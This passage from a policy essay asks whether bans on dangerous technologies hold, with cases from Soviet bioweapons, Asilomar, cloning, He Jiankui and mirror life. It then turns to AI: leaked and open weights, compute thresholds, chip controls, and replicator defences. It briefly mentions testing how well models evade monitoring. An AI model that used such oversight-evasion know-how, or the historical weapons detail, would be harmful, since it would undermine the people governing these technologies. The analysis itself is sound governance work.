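This is the best evidence for Kurzweil's warning, but it does not fit his version very well. He expected the expertise to pass to terrorists, but it was a superpower that cheated. He also expected everyone else to lose the knowledge they needed to respond, but the convention permits defensive research and the United States continued it. The Soviet Union had already been making biological weapons for decades, so the ban did not push it into doing so, though it did stop a rival that complied from making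 them too.

The lack of inspection also meant that the Americans could not prove they had stopped, and Soviet officials did not believe them. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and a colleague that, according to KGB briefings, the United States was still making biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some Soviet defence officials thought biological weapons were useless, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have helped their case, but they did not win the argument.

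Iraq also cheated. It signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, and in the meantime it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It admitted to an offensive programme in 1995, after years of pressure from UN inspectors. Those inspectors had greater powers than any treaty provides, which Iraq had accepted after losing a war.

Some members broke the convention, but most seem to have complied, and no country has used the banned weapons in a major attack. Joy's example is therefore a success if the aim was to keep most countries from making the weapons, though the ban did not ensure that nobody had them.

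### The pause of 1974

A much shorter halt, to certain genetic experiments, worked far better. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about putting genes from cancer viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

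The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. No breach of the pause has come to light, but there was a small breach of the rules that replaced it. In 1977 a team in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the US authorities had not yet certified. The scientists said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. A reporter for *Science* made the affair public.

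Nobody took the research underground because there was little reason to. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the list was short and specific, and everyone expected the halt to end soon. Anyone who cheated would have gained only a few months' lead and a paper that was embarrassing to publish. The episode is good evidence for the narrow limits that Kurzweil favoured, and for temporary pauses generally, but weak evidence about permanent bans. It also doesn't show that the pause prevented a disaster, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared.

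Even in this case, no appeal to conscience would have reached the Soviet weapons program. The Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat to make weapons with genetic engineering while Western biologists were debating how to make it safe. Soviet biology was well behind at the time, so its scientists may not have been able to do the postponed experiments anyway. Zilinskas thinks that some of them promoted genetic engineering to the military partly to bring the new science into the country at all.

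### Cloned people and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries later banned human cloning, though the United States never passed a federal law against it. In 2001 several doctors were promising to clone a person anyway. Yudkowsky thought a backlash might keep cloning "a highly secretive, expensive proposition" in poor countries and out of the mainstream.

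The ban on human cloning has worked better than that. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced a cloned baby girl. It never produced the child or a DNA test. Nobody else has offered credible evidence of a cloned baby, although scientists cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013 and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018.

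The law is only part of the explanation. Cloning was wasteful and dangerous (the Scottish team fused 277 pairs of cells to get one lamb), and few people want a clone when ordinary fertility treatment will give them a child. No army or company needs one, and one secret clone would harm few people. Human cloning is therefore an easy case, and we cannot infer from it what would happen with a technology that promised wealth or military power.

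Germline editing, which changes an embryo's genes in ways its descendants would inherit, is a harder case because someone did break the rules. Chinese health regulations had forbidden using edited embryos to start a pregnancy since 2003, and most scientists in the field agreed it was far too early to try. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, tried anyway. In November 2018, after *MIT Technology Review* found his documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials, he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born later.

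He Jiankui had wanted to copy a natural mutation that protects against HIV, but the twins' edits did not match it, and at least one girl seemed to have a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval documents, and in December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made such gene-editing work a specific crime.

Some scientists abroad had known about He Jiankui's project and had not reported it, which is discouraging for Joy's idea of relying on whistleblowers. But the project was never going to stay hidden for long, because He Jiankui wanted to be famous for it and had prepared publicity videos. A scientist who breaks a ban for fame eventually has to reveal the work, but a weapons programme can be kept secret.

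There is no good evidence of a wider underground trade in edited babies since then. The ban now faces pressure from people who want to lift it. In 2025 American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said openly that they were working towards editing embryos safely. If they persuade governments to lift the ban, regulation will replace it, as it replaced the 1974 pause.

### Mirror life

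The closest thing to what Joy proposed began in December 2024, when 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues not to create "mirror life". Many of the molecules in living things can take left-handed or right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds proteins from left-handed components and DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the opposite. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might largely fail to notice it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not easily attack it. The scientists feared that it could spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

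Several signatories had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that aim. The signatories thought building one was at least ten years away and would take large investments. They asked funders not to pay for it unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not object to single mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Further meetings in 2025, including in Paris and Manchester, discussed at what stage between a mirror molecule and a mirror cell research should be forbidden.

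This proposal has most of what Joy's essay lacked. It is specific about what to avoid, and the scientists acted before anyone could make it. Not making it would sacrifice little, since almost all the benefits come from molecules rather than whole organisms. For now, only a few advanced laboratories could make serious progress, so few people need to be persuaded.

By December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had made a mirror bacterium or was secretly trying to. That is weak evidence that the ban works, because nobody yet knows how to build one. The ban will be harder to maintain if tools improve enough for an ordinary laboratory to do it. Society could tolerate a failure to prevent cloning, but it might not be able to tolerate even one mirror bacterium.

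### Were the cheats slower, smaller or less safe?

| Secret project | Size | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of people | Often slow: one plant needed five years to produce an anthrax weapon from another institute's instructions | The 1979 leak killed at least 66 people |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons | A small group inside a rich cult | Years of work and no effective weapon | A harmless strain of anthrax |
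| He Jiankui's edited babies | A small team with help from a few doctors | Ahead of all open work | Edits that missed their target, and forged approval |
| Clonaid | Unclear | No proven result | Unclear |

Private groups that worked in secret were small and most failed, but a government could hide an enormous project. This supports the idea that S is low for a ban on something only a criminal or a cult would want, and much higher for a ban that a great power wants to break. Recent AI treaty proposals have to deal with great powers, so their supporters put a lot of effort into inspection.

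He Jiankui was first to edit a baby's genes only because better-qualified, law-abiding teams, which could have done it by 2018, chose not to. A ban therefore lets someone who breaks it be first without being especially skilled. This is a real drawback, and Kurzweil could have made more of it.

Secret work does look less safe. He Jiankui had no independent reviewers to tell him that his edits were poor, and the Soviet authorities misled doctors in Sverdlovsk about what was killing their patients. But open laboratories have accidents too, and in 1978 smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer. Secret work was also dangerous long before the treaty of 1972 created a ban to evade. Zilinskas recounts that in 1937 a Soviet weapons scientist unknowingly infected himself with plague, travelled to Moscow to report on a vaccine, and infected two other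 people. All three died.

These comparisons are all biased because we know only about the cheats who failed to keep their secret. Aum Shinrikyo attacked people, He Jiankui talked about his work, and defectors exposed the Soviet program. A quiet and competent project might still be unknown, so the record probably makes secret work look rarer and clumsier than it is.

### Hughes on regulation and inspection

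The obvious remedy for the convention's failure is to add inspectors. The sociologist James Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed with Joy that the dangers were real but thought bans "cannot and will not be implemented". He wanted worldwide regulation instead, with international agencies monitoring laboratories, tracking dangerous specimens and watching scientific publications. Countries that refused to cooperate would face sanctions and ultimately military force. He endorsed a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church to program every DNA synthesiser not to make dangerous sequences, fit it with an electronic locator, and sell it only to approved laboratories.

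Hughes used the Soviet programme as an argument against relinquishment, because other countries needed research on vaccines and detectors to protect themselves from cheats. That is a good argument against banning all work on pathogens, but not against the convention, which bans weapons and allows defences.

Hughes's own plan needs governments to accept more inspection than they ever have. The United States and the Soviet Union both refused to let outsiders inspect their biodefence laboratories freely, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. (Hughes wrongly writes that it withdrew from the convention itself.) A country that won't let inspectors enforce a ban is unlikely to let them enforce regulations. Hughes admitted that his agencies might sound as quixotic as relinquishment. He also doubted that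 inspection would be enough, since dangerous biology can be done in very small premises, and he thought the idea of a "facility" was "completely irrelevant" for AI. The size of today's data centres suggests that he was too pessimistic about AI.

Hughes's argument about openness was stronger. He argued that the main threats come from secret military programmes and closed regimes, not from public science, and that unions and civic groups in free countries do some of the inspectors' work. The long concealment at Sverdlovsk is consistent with this, and He Jiankui's exposure suggests that journalists can help too. Hughes's argument also implies that a ban enforced with heavy secrecy could weaken one of the better ways of catching violators.

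### Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom used a thought experiment to work out how much enforcement would be enough if knowledge alone allowed mass destruction. He imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

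Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without hinting at the reason. If he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, the government would have to close university departments without explaining why. The dismissed physicists would try to guess the secret. Some would guess correctly, and some of those would tell friends to show that they knew. Spies and careless staff would leak it, and foreign scientists would find it for themselves. Governments would then have to confiscate glass, metal or batteries, which are everywhere.

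This account of why a ban might fail is better than Kurzweil's because each step is specific. It requires only curious people, not a well-funded underground laboratory. But it applies to a discovery so simple that someone could work it out by thinking and then use it at home. Work on mirror life, germline editing and the Soviet weapons took far more than that.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

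He gives little support to relinquishment as a general answer, because he thinks stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. But he thinks giving up particular dangerous lines of work can make sense. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. He also thinks it can help to "buy a little time" even if every bad technology arrives eventually. For biology, he suggests vetting the staff of some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

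If the weapon is easy enough to make, none of this will be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder regardless of punishment, which means over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He thinks halving their number would cut the risk by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether the next weapon would let one person kill a million people or everybody, and in the worst cases a single attacker is enough.

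He therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software watches the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to send the police. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. For some technologies, the system would have to be running before anyone discovered them.

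Bostrom says that he leaves most of the drawbacks out of the paper and that a full judgement would have to include them. They are large, because governments committed most of the mass killings of the twentieth century, and a tyrant who controlled this system could be almost impossible to remove. The system would also make it easy to suppress the unions and civic groups on which Hughes relied. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to an early version of the paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to this kind of attack, and warned against relying too much on governance.

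Hanson's doubt matters most for deciding when to start watching everybody. The evidence from biology suggests that mass destruction is getting easier for trained people but is still beyond most others, so watching everybody is not yet justified. Watching the few laboratories that could make a mirror cell would cost far less money and restrict far less freedom.

The danger of surveillance can go into the formula as an extra risk on the side of the ban. Suppose universal surveillance made a ban 95 per cent likely to hold. With S at 90 per cent, the remaining risk would be 4.5 per cent. If open development carried a 20 per cent risk, surveillance would be worth having only if its own chance of leading to something equally terrible were below about 15 per cent. Someone who put the risk of open development at 80 per cent should accept universal surveillance even at a 75 per cent chance of permanent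 tyranny, if tyranny is as bad as the disaster. That is a good reason to be very careful before believing a figure like 80 per cent.

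## Can AI software be kept in few hands?

Joy wrote that ideas can be copied freely and never taken back. AI models look like the extreme case, because a finished model is a computer file. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, restated Joy's worry in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, which covers AI and synthetic biology. He wanted "containment", meaning the power to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down these technologies. He doubted that this was possible, because useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread, but he thought people had to manage it anyway. One of his proposals was to use the limited supply of advanced chips to buy time. That proposal depends on AI needing hardware as well as files that can be copied.

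The claim that nobody can contain software covers three different activities: copying a finished model, training an equally good one, and independently discovering a method that its inventors kept secret. A government might fail completely to prevent one of these but do fairly well at preventing another.

| Activity | What it takes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | The file, and enough chips to run it | How well the owner guards the file |
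| Training an equal model | A known method, data, and far more chips | The supply of chips |
| Rediscovering a method | Researchers, chips for experiments, and perhaps a hint | Time |

### Copying a finished model

Training an AI model produces a long list of numbers, called its weights, which determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without knowing how its developer made it.

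In 2023 Meta was unable to get back the weights of its LLaMA language models after they leaked. It had announced the models in February, the largest with 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove the copies on people's own computers. Within another two weeks programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops, and a group at Stanford had spent less than $600 training one to follow instructions. In July Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

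The IAEA can notice stolen plutonium because the remaining stock no longer matches the records. Someone who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an auditor would find nothing missing. Recovering every copy would mean searching every disk in the world.

Companies now deliberately publish the weights of many models, known as open-weight models. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists the main releases since LLaMA. Chinese companies made most of those from 2025 and 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the usual definition of open source requires. People who download such a model can use and adapt it, but they could not recreate it from scratch.

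A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban customers. It can do none of this once people run the model themselves. The safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on tasks in offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Decoder quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as calling open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI also recognises their benefits. Users can keep their data private, pay less, and rely on a model that its developer cannot alter or withdraw. Mozilla's examples include farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava where there is no signal.

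Running a copy still takes hardware, and the largest models take a lot of it. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, as is common, the file would take up 1.4 terabytes. That would fit on an ordinary disk drive, but a model runs fast only if its weights are in the chips' own memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 18 of them.

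MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside a declared site. The limit would not prevent this, because it is based on computing power and not memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same computing power as the H100 and 141 gigabytes of memory, so twelve H200s could hold the model with some room to spare. Twelve cost several hundred thousand dollars, and at present anyone can rent them by the hour.

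Twelve chips can run one copy of the model, and a data centre with 100,000 could run about 8,000 copies. One copy may be enough for somebody who wants advice on growing a virus, but it is little use for running thousands of automated programmers. Controls on chips can therefore limit how widely people use a model even after its weights are public. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China, so these two governments could supervise most of it.

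### How far behind the open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the programmer and writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how long it takes for an ability that one company sells to become something anyone can download. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from its release date to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release |
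|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but the gap had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open-weight release. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each model can complete.

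The lag in hacking ability may be a bit longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, bases that estimate on a comparison of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives 4 to 7 months for slightly older models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

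These lags are probably somewhat too short. Developers can train on the questions in public tests, deliberately or not, and *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests, against 4 to 6 months on public ones. Raschka also points out that a laboratory may have had a model in private before selling it. The time a dangerous ability stays in few hands includes that private period.

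The lag mostly reflects how long a well-equipped competitor takes to train an equal model and decide to publish it, rather than how quickly software leaks. Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro at great expense and gave it away, as Amazon did with Ergo. A law against publishing weights would have to control only a modest number of companies. Its main difficulty would be that they are in different countries, and an American ban would not have stopped Moonshot or Z.ai. Mozilla, which favours open models, reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

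### The computation needed to train an equal model

Someone who can't get the weights of a leading model has to train another. Until December 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much computation that takes, because laboratories keep the figures secret from their competitors.

The figures come from an argument about how to slow AI down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories stop at agreed levels of "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and continue only once they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its own figures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released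 in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records.

Outsiders had generally overestimated the training runs of one of the most closely watched companies in the world, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to enforce a limit by monitoring from a distance.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking computation. Some plans assume that governments can let improved methods circulate freely, because they would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. If 10²⁶ operations are enough for a leading model, the poster wrote, dangerous training on unmonitored chips may be quite close. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models leaves room for the very best to have used more.

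The alarm is premature for training runs of this size. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and so about two centuries for 10²⁶. Finishing the larger run in four months would take about 10,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies could probably find. The draft treaty also forbids training above 10²⁴ operations, one hundredth of the figure Kaplan gave.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for laws that apply only from 10²⁶. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that such a threshold alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish thought this would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already recommended using computation only as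 a first filter to select models for closer examination, and updating the threshold as technology changed.

### How fast a fixed limit goes out of date

Any limit of this kind weakens as training methods improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and tests on a single scale so that they could compare models never evaluated on the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much ability a given amount of computation produces, rises about sixfold a year, compared with the threefold rise assumed in MIRI's draft.

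If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ after t years. This falls to 10²⁴ when gᵗ = 100, so t = log 100 ÷ log g, or 2.6 years at sixfold a year. The table also shows when somebody with a single H100, which can do about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, could train a model as good as today's. The last column assumes instead that the dangerous model would take 10²⁸ operations now.

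| Yearly gain in efficiency | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ | From 10²⁶ to one H100 running for a year | From 10²⁸ to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 4.5 years | 5.1 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 7.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 years | 20 years | 22.7 years |

A hundredfold fall in the computing power needed would also leave inspectors looking for far fewer chips. A project that needs 10,000 H100s for four months today would then need only 100, and MIRI thinks hidden chips become difficult to find at about that number. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, it would reach that level in the middle of 2029.

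In the middle column, Yudkowsky's lone hacker becomes a possibility again. At sixfold a year, the hacker could start training a model like today's best in about 2031. I would not rely much on that date, and the reported trend need not continue. A model may need some minimum number of weights to hold what it knows, and a method that works in a data centre may do little for a single chip.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, expected a slower decline, with the cost of training a model of any given ability falling about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, including the effect of better chips.

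### Would methods keep improving under a ban?

All these rates come from years in which companies could run experiments as large as they could afford. A ban would limit the size of experiments, and some methods are worthwhile only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of a model at a time, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers confined to small runs would gain little from it and might well discard it.

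Davidson asked whether AI systems could improve themselves explosively on a fixed stock of chips. He concluded that the effect works against such an explosion but is probably small, because companies measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow much in between. In another invented example, a year's new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient at the new, larger scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the old one. A hundredfold fall would take 3.8 years at the first rate and 5 years at the second, a useful but not large delay.

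A ban would be harsher than the situation Davidson considered because it would cut the largest runs by a factor of a hundred or more instead of holding them level. Methods already in use would therefore lose some of their value too.

But researchers would still have the models that existed when the ban began. Epoch AI says developers increasingly rely on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, and on training data generated by other models. Regulators often don't count the computation that went into the larger model or the generated data, so producing these models takes more computation than the totals show. If nobody could train a better large model, distillation would help people catch up with the best existing one but probably not get far beyond it.

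Researchers could also do more with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores as 127 and 149. Kaplan therefore objected to limiting loss alone, saying that laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning and could spend the waiting time looking for better methods. He preferred to combine tests of what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the development work AI is doing.

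MIRI's limit covers later training as well as the first stage, so it would close part of this gap. People could still devise new training methods, and use existing models to help. Pachocki expects a burst of such methods could come as early as 2027, partly through work done by AI. Under a ban on large runs, efficiency would probably keep rising, but by less than sixfold a year. Nobody has tried such a ban, so any more exact figure would be a guess.

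### Discoveries that more than one laboratory can make

Keeping a method secret has so far delayed competitors by months. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later and published the weights and a description of its method. Training R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

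OpenAI later told reporters it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers, so R1 may not have been a wholly independent discovery. But the release of o1 had already shown every competitor that the approach worked. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also had the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built.

The US government referred to a more serious case in an announcement on 2 December 2026, and three days later Anthropic (2026) gave some details in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods.

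The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed, so a third laboratory could find them without stealing anything. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". They are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and it is not clear whether they found the same weaknesses. If they found the same ones a few days apart, secrecy would do very little to delay others, while a gap of several months would be more encouraging. For now, outsiders can tell only that secrecy causes some delay.

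The warning itself may shorten that time, because the two companies could not ask the world to replace its cryptography without revealing that something was wrong with it. Szilard faces the same problem in Bostrom's thought experiment, where asking for precautions would give a hint. Even a short delay is still useful, because safer standards already exist and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027.

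Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Kurzweil made a similar argument about nanotechnology. This argument suits both companies, which want to continue their research, but their own case only partly supports it. Both used unreleased models from laboratories with enormous computing power. An adversary without such a model might have needed many more years, so a limit on training could have delayed this discovery for everyone.

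### What control of chips can still do

CNAS expected leading research to concentrate in a few companies because of its rising cost, even as older abilities became cheap enough to spread widely. Supporters of chip controls can accept both predictions. A downloaded model stays about as capable as it was, apart from what its owner can add with modest further training. Building a much better model or running a great many copies takes thousands of chips. A government that supervises the data centres can therefore slow the most advanced work and limit large-scale use, even if it never recovers any downloaded models.

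Critics can answer that a model doesn't have to be the most advanced to be dangerous. If today's models can seriously help someone planning an attack, chip controls come too late, because people already have copies of models only a few months behind them. Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit on computing power as methods improved, until it covered ordinary computers.

The critics are right about models at the level of late 2026. Their argument is weaker for superintelligence, because nobody has built it, so there is no file to leak. Nobody knows how much computation building it would take. If it would take 10²⁸ operations or more with present methods, controls on chips could keep it out of reach for years, and for longer if they also slowed research. If a few new ideas would let someone build it with 10²⁴, the controls would fail much sooner.

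In either case the controls have to be in place before anyone trains the dangerous model. Joy wanted people to stop before the discovery. With AI, governments can still act later, between the discovery of a method and the large training run that uses it. Once that run has finished and the weights have leaked, chips limit only how many copies people can run.

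## Do defences keep pace with attacks?

Once a dangerous model or gene sequence is public, people have to rely on defences. Kurzweil wanted narrow limits to give people time to build those defences, so his alternative to a ban works only if the defences are ready before the attacks.

### Drexler's shield and Joy's objection

Drexler had proposed a defence against replicators in 1986. *Engines Of Creation* calls it an "active shield", an automatic system "designed to protect without threatening". One example was a set of weapons in space that would detect and shoot down a mass launch of missiles by either side, without a general commanding it from day to day. Against replicators, the shield would be a kind of immune system for the living world, made of tiny machines that find and destroy dangerous replicators.

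Drexler conceded that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems to stop them, "just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system". Engineers would also need assemblers to build those systems, so for a while people could make dangerous replicators but not defend against them. Drexler hoped that the leading country could get through this period with sealed laboratories and secrecy.

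*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, a later essay, argues that the immune system must be in place before gray goo becomes possible. It describes an attacker who first scatters seeds throughout the living world. Each seed could then multiply a thousand trillionfold in about 90 minutes, through 50 doublings. But if Drexler was right about the order of events, nobody can have the immune system ready that early. In that case, the plan depends on restraint for a time, as Bostrom's differential technological development does.

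Joy thought the shield itself would be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from "developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. He thought shields against engineered diseases and robots would have similar faults, and that they would come too late and be at least as dangerous to develop as the threats they were meant to stop.

The claim that "nothing could prevent it" is too strong. Drexler's answer was to use spare parts. He imagined a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With one spare cable the bridge lasts about ten years, and with five it lasts more than ten million. A reader found a mistake in the arithmetic, but the principle is sound. However, spares protect only against parts that fail independently and by chance, and an enemy would look for a flaw that all the parts share. To avoid shared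 flaws, Drexler proposed that several teams design the system separately, which would help but could hardly rule out every common mistake.

In a 2001 mailing-list discussion of the shield, John Marlow pointed out that it would be useless unless its weapons were superior to all others. This is a better version of Joy's objection because it applies even to a shield that never malfunctions. Such a shield would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and everyone else would have to trust its builders.

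Anders Sandberg expected less of a shield. When Bostrom asked on the same list in 1997 whether anyone had studied the idea, Sandberg answered that natural immune systems do fairly well but use a lot of energy. He thought active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect, which would be good enough against something like a cold.

### How much warning would there be?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, written partly in response to Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast replicators could consume the biosphere. He estimated that the simplest would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. Without other limits, its descendants could consume the biosphere in about two hours. Wind would take about a month to spread them around the world from one place, but an attacker who released them at a million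 evenly spaced sites could reduce that to 40 minutes.

Heat is a more serious limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, so that converting the world's five trillion tonnes of living matter releases about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, so the last doubling takes at least:

t = E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

E is the heat released, R the Earth's radius, ε a measure of how well its surface radiates, σ a physical constant, T the surface temperature in kelvins, and S the heat from sunlight. At 300 kelvins (27°C), the Earth would radiate about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts more than it gets from the sun. Losing 5 × 10²³ joules at that rate takes 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months. Each earlier doubling takes about half as long as the next, so the whole hot phase lasts about seven months. Faster replicators would heat the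 planet more, and above 100°C the water in their food would boil.

| Scenario | Time available |
|---|---|
| Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C | About 20 months |
| Replicators that warm it to 27°C | About 7 months |
| As in the second row, but releasing a tenth of the heat per kilogram | About 3 weeks |
| Airborne replicators, from the first 1% of dimming to a dark sky | About 3.5 hours |

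The three-week figure comes from the programmer Hal Finney. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) welcomed Freitas's numbers but disputed the reassuring conclusion. He argued that plants waste much less energy than Freitas's replicators, and that an attacker trying to avoid detection would prioritise efficiency. He also thought the 20-month case absurd, since people would notice that New York was gone long before they noticed the warming. That objection is fair, but it also means that defenders would have ways to detect an attack besides measuring the warming.

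The airborne replicators are more alarming. They would live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and Freitas calculated that a robust type could multiply about 2.7-fold every 2,750 seconds. They would grow from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of the number needed to block the sun in 2,750 × ln 100 seconds, or 3.5 hours. He hoped that better dust monitors might find them at a hundred-millionth of the final mass, which by the same formula would give defenders about 14 hours.

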